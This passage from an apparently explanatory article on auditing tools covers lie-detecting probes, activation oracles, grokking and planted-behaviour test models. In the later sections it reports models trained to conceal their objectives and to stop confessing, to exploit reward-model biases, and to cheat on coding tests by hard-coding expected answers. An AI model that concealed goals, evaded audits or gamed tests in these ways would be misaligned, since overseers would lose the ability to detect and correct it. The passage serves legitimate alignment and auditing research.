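Both losses fall as the overall AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.73. The probe isn't overfitting, because its loss on fresh examples is still falling. The objective may be wrong, or the drop in AUROC may be temporary.

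**Test 2.** The auditor trains five copies on the 100,000 examples with different seeds.

| Copy (invented) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on fresh examples | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| AUROC, all pairs | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Among the five copies, those with lower loss are worse lie detectors. This makes it less likely that the decline is temporary, but all five could be in the same bad basin of the loss landscape.

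In Test 3, AUROC on cases where the shortcut misleads falls from 0.55 to 0.30 as data are added. The probe is relying more and more on the instruction.

In test 4, the auditor takes conversations in which the assistant was instructed to lie, deletes the instruction but keeps the lies, and recomputes the activations. The average probability of a lie drops from 0.85 to 0.62 according to the probe trained on 10,000 examples, and from 0.95 to 0.31 according to the one trained on 100,000. This supports the result of test 3, although deleting the instruction may also change how the assistant represents the false statement.

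**Test 5.** The auditor trains another probe of the same design on the 100,000 examples plus 500 of the hand-checked conversations, giving those 500 enough extra weight to counteract the shortcut. Among the other 500 conversations, this probe has an AUROC of 0.89 on those where the shortcut misleads. The activations therefore contain the information, and the probe is large enough to use it.

**Test 7** compares losses, using the new probe as the good solution. On 10,000 fresh examples from the original source, the new probe's loss is 0.17, compared with 0.14 for the original probe. The standard error of the difference is 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The new probe detects lies better but has a higher loss because it doesn't use a cue that is right 95% of the time in the training data.

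The objective is most likely misspecified. Another 100,000 examples from the same source would probably make the probe worse. The auditor should collect lies told without instruction, and honest answers given despite an instruction to lie, until the instruction no longer predicts the label.

Now suppose the new probe's loss in test 7 had been 0.11 instead of 0.17, with every other result unchanged. The better lie detector would then have the lowest loss under the original objective, but training would have failed to reach it. All five seeds would have ended in the same bad basin, where lower loss goes with heavier use of the shortcut. The diagnosis would then be undertraining, and the auditor could keep the original data and objective and continue training from the new probe's weights.

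## How far can the tests be trusted when nobody knows the right answer?

All eight tests rely on a score that measures what the auditor cares about. Some also need a training run long enough to judge, a good version of the tool for comparison, or cases with known answers. Without these, an auditor may blame a sound tool's objective, or keep training a tool that will never improve.

### When the score falls but the tool is no worse

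Jakkli and colleagues first reported activation oracles' near-chance results in the post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, where they wrote that it was very difficult to evaluate how well the oracles worked. Bauer and colleagues later traced much of the failure to detect sycophancy (changing an answer to please the user) to the scoring. The oracle tended to answer "No" whatever the question, so its accuracy on a sycophancy task was 0.50. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when the reasoning was sycophantic than when it wasn't, and its AUROC was 0.83.

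Accuracy depends on a threshold, here a 50% probability of "Yes". AUROC, also called ROC AUC or AUC, depends only on how the cases are ranked, so it needs no threshold. The invented figures below show how accuracy and AUROC can diverge during training.

| Case (invented) | Sycophantic? | Probability of "Yes", earlier checkpoint | Probability of "Yes", later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.77 | 0.40 |
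| B | Yes | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| C | Yes | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| D | Yes | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| E | No | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| F | No | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| G | No | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| H | No | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The earlier checkpoint gets seven of the eight cases right. The later one answers "No" every time, so its accuracy is 50%. But both checkpoints rank the cases in the same order. The sycophantic case scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs of one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic case, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. Lowering the threshold to 0.18 would bring the later checkpoint back to seven out of eight. An auditor who plotted only accuracy would conclude that the extra training had damaged the oracle.

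AUROC can't replace accuracy, because an auditor with a single conversation needs an answer rather than a ranking, and finding a better threshold takes labelled examples. Plotting both measures helps distinguish a tool that has lost an ability from one whose threshold has shifted.

Bauer and colleagues found that the wording of the question affected accuracy much more than AUROC. An auditor can ask every checkpoint each question in the same few wordings and average the results. The amount of input also matters. On a task about why a model was about to change course in its reasoning, an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last token's activation alone and 2.10 from the activations of the last 50 tokens.

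Open-ended answers need a grader, usually another language model, and graders make mistakes. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If the share of true claims falls from 60% to 50% during training, the share the grader accepts falls from 62% to 55%, so the decline is still visible. But if the later claims sound more convincing and the grader accepts 35% of the false ones, it accepts 62.5% of all claims, which hides the decline.

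The opposite error is also possible. When Bauer and colleagues switched an oracle to their new training questions, it at first seemed to hallucinate more. They attribute this to its more specific answers, which make false claims easier for a grader to catch. Checking some of the grader's decisions by hand at every checkpoint would show whether the grader's error rates have changed.

A metric with a threshold can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns. Suppose a tool makes ten independent claims in each description, and the auditor counts only descriptions with no false claims. As the share of true claims rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, the share of perfect descriptions rises from 11% to 35% to 60%. Plotting the share of true claims instead would show no jump.

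### Flat curves that end in a jump

Some jumps in performance are real. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to fill in tables of mathematical operations, such as division modulo 97. In one run, a network trained on half the table got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other half until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. They called this delayed improvement grokking.

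The loss on the held-out half rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, then fell. An auditor watching the training and held-out curves during the rise would have diagnosed overfitting and probably stopped training.

Training for longer does not always make a network generalise. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the operation's table. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) notes that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalise or may never do so, and the ordinary training and test curves do not show which. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) adds that similar curves can have different causes.

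More data often shortens the delay before a network generalises. On one task, when a network trained on only 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table from the training data raised the typical time to generalise by 40–50%. With larger training sets, the training and held-out curves stayed closer together. An auditor who suspects a delay can therefore add fresh examples instead of waiting. If the held-out curve stays flat with much more data, grokking is a less likely explanation.

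Long delays before a model generalizes seem less common outside artificial tasks. *Omnigrok* (2022) found grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was relatively weak and required a slightly unusual training setup. Grokking improves performance on fresh examples from the training source, so it gives no reason to expect that more training will help a tool that already does well on such examples but badly on the target metric.

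The training loss itself can also stay flat and then drop. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied this in a small network trained to add each number in a list to its neighbour, modulo 17. During the plateau, the network increasingly attended to the right pairs of numbers, although the loss barely moved. Measuring this progress required knowing which pairs were right, which an auditor usually doesn't know. The network also repeated the same output during the plateau, and its internal vectors for different positions became nearly parallel. Both signs can be detected without knowing the right answer, and both faded as performance improved. The researchers also found them early in the pretraining of real language models.

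Several 2026 papers try to predict grokking before it happens. Xu takes two batches of training examples, A and B, and updates the network on A and then B. Starting again from the same parameters, Xu updates it on B and then A, and computes

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two resulting sets of parameters, η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches at the starting parameters. D is zero if the order of the updates makes no difference. On a task that turns commands into actions, D rose before 11 of the 12 networks that generalised did so. On a task about nested parentheses, it rose beforehand in all 15. But only two of the 29 networks in these experiments failed to generalise, so they offer little evidence about false alarms.

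Wang, Ying and Kanamori measured false alarms in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026). Their method tracks the probabilities that a network gives to correct answers and raises an alarm when a simple model of how they change fits much worse than usual. Its AUROC was 0.93 on 17 test runs of modular addition. At the chosen threshold, it caught four of the five runs that grokked, typically about 1,070 steps in advance, but it also raised false alarms in six of the 12 that did not. On runs with a different set of random seeds, the same threshold caught none of the runs that grokked. They do not claim that their method is a universal predictor.

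*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports finding no earlier account that identifies a single measure that reliably precedes the jump in generalisation, predicts it with known accuracy, and has a stable threshold across tasks. All this work uses small networks on artificial tasks, so an auditor can't yet rely on such a signal to decide whether to keep training a real tool.

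A network may still be changing after its test accuracy jumps. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) estimates how many directions two networks use in their embeddings, the tables of vectors for input symbols. Around the jump, the figures were about 46 and 48. After much longer training, the first network, which never fully generalised, was still at about 42, but the second had dropped to about 12. Truong also cites work by Prakash and Martin in which test accuracy later fell back to chance while training accuracy stayed perfect. An auditor should therefore test a tool again some time after a jump.

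### When there is no good solution to compare with

Two of the eight tests need a good version of the tool, but a tool of that size and design may be unable to do the job. In that case, its poor performance is weak evidence about whether the objective is right.

The auditor can check whether a tool is too small by training a larger version on the same data with the same objective. If the larger tool has a lower loss on fresh examples and a better target metric, the original may have been too small. But larger networks can also be easier to train, so the original may have been able to express the better solution even though training didn't find it. To tell which, the auditor can train a tool of the original size to copy the larger one's outputs. If the copy works nearly as well, size was not the problem, and the copy can serve as the good solution in the other tests. If the copy is poor, the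 tool may be too small, or the copying may have failed for another reason.

If the larger tool has a lower loss but scores worse on the metric, the objective is probably wrong, because the extra capacity has helped the tool fit something unwanted. If it does no better on either measure, both tools may be stuck, or the activations may not contain the answer. The comparison also assumes that both tools do the same job. A larger activation oracle may store more facts and make better inferences, so it can give more correct answers without reading the activations any better.

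Another option is to build an artificial problem with a known solution that the tool can represent. Gopalani and Hu could rule out a lack of capacity because their one-layer network solved the addition task perfectly. The plateau disappeared when they fixed the attention layer and embeddings at their final values and trained everything else from scratch, but it remained when they instead fixed the embeddings or the later processing layer. The network's main difficulty was therefore learning where to attend.

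An artificial problem can expose a fault in the objective or the training, as it did for sparse autoencoders that drifted away from the true features. But applying the result to a real language model assumes that the artificial problem resembles the real one in the ways that affect the tool. A real model may not combine its features by addition, for example, and a tool that succeeds with five features may be too small for millions.

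Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that they can't directly check an NLA description of a model suspecting it is being tested, because the model's beliefs are unobservable. They instead compared situations in which suspicion was more or less likely. Suspicion appeared in the NLA's descriptions more often for test conversations than for real traffic, and less often after the team rewrote the tests to be more realistic. This is useful evidence, but an NLA that only detected artificial-looking text could produce the same pattern.

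### Test models with planted behaviours

Researchers can create cases with known answers by training a hidden behaviour into a model, called a model organism, and then checking whether a tool helps people find it. One example is the model that exploits invented biases of reward models, which Marks and colleagues built in 2025 and trained to conceal its objective. Four teams looked for the objective without being told what it was, and three found it.

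Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, because one model is not enough to compare tools. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training one set of models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other set on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour.

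Many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked. The researchers therefore collected these confessions, had a language model rewrite them to remove the admission, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. All the models learned to imitate these replies, and half also learned to avoid the original confessions, which made them harder to audit.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had another language model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, which raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on the models that had learned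 to avoid confessions.

Some tools produced useful evidence but didn't help the agent, which the paper calls the tool-to-agent gap. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons:

- **The agent didn't use the tool.** In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion without the extra model, the agent never tried it.
- **The tool distracted the agent.** One tool changed the target's activations to make it more honest, but the target often confessed to faults it did not have. Success fell to 22.3%.
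- **The agent didn't understand the evidence.** One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output format of such problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Because of this gap, the investigator may be at fault when a later checkpoint gives more accurate descriptions but audits don't improve. The auditor should score the descriptions separately and read what the investigator did with them. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to depend less on how researchers package a tool.

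### Whether the results apply to natural faults

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training on one narrow behaviour can leave a clear trace in a model's activations, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They chose three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk into small models with seven methods, which they adjusted so that the models showed the quirk about equally often.

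Activation oracles still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. They identified it 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% when the researchers had worked the quirk into the original developer's own preference data, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. The average was 16.3% when the researchers trained clean models on the outputs of models with a quirk. No method of instilling a quirk was consistently the easiest or hardest to audit across quirks and base models. Mixing in unrelated data, which earlier work had found makes quirks harder to detect, lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

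Szablewski and colleagues concluded that current test models are poor substitutes for real faults. They also found that tools generally worked best when they could compare the test model with the original. A model with a natural fault may have no clean original to compare it with.

A different problem is that planting a behaviour can damage a model, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) report in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They examined 80 published models that make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, and retrained each with a gentler method. On a chat test, the published versions scored 85.7% of the base model's score, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the base model's. The more retraining improved a model's general abilities, the more it tended to improve results from the logit lens, a method that converts activations directly into likely output words.

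Test models may therefore be too easy to audit in some ways and too hard in others. A narrow behaviour may leave an unusually clear trace, while damage to the model may hide what a tool could otherwise read. The evidence for the second effect is correlational, so something else about the training method could explain it.

Wang and colleagues suggest moving the trained model's weights part of the way back to the base model's:

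W = (1 − q)·W_base + q·W_trained

where q is between 0 and 1. A smaller q preserves more of the original model but weakens the planted behaviour. This makes a test model more like its base model, but whether it also makes the behaviour more like a natural fault is a separate question. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* also argues for more natural test models.

Tools have found some faults that nobody planted, including the malformed training data that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced with NLA descriptions. These cases show that a tool can work outside planted tests, but not how many faults it missed. Auditors can use test models to count the misses for planted behaviours. An auditor who uses test models to compare two checkpoints of a tool should plant each behaviour by several methods, and be wary of any difference that appears with only one method.
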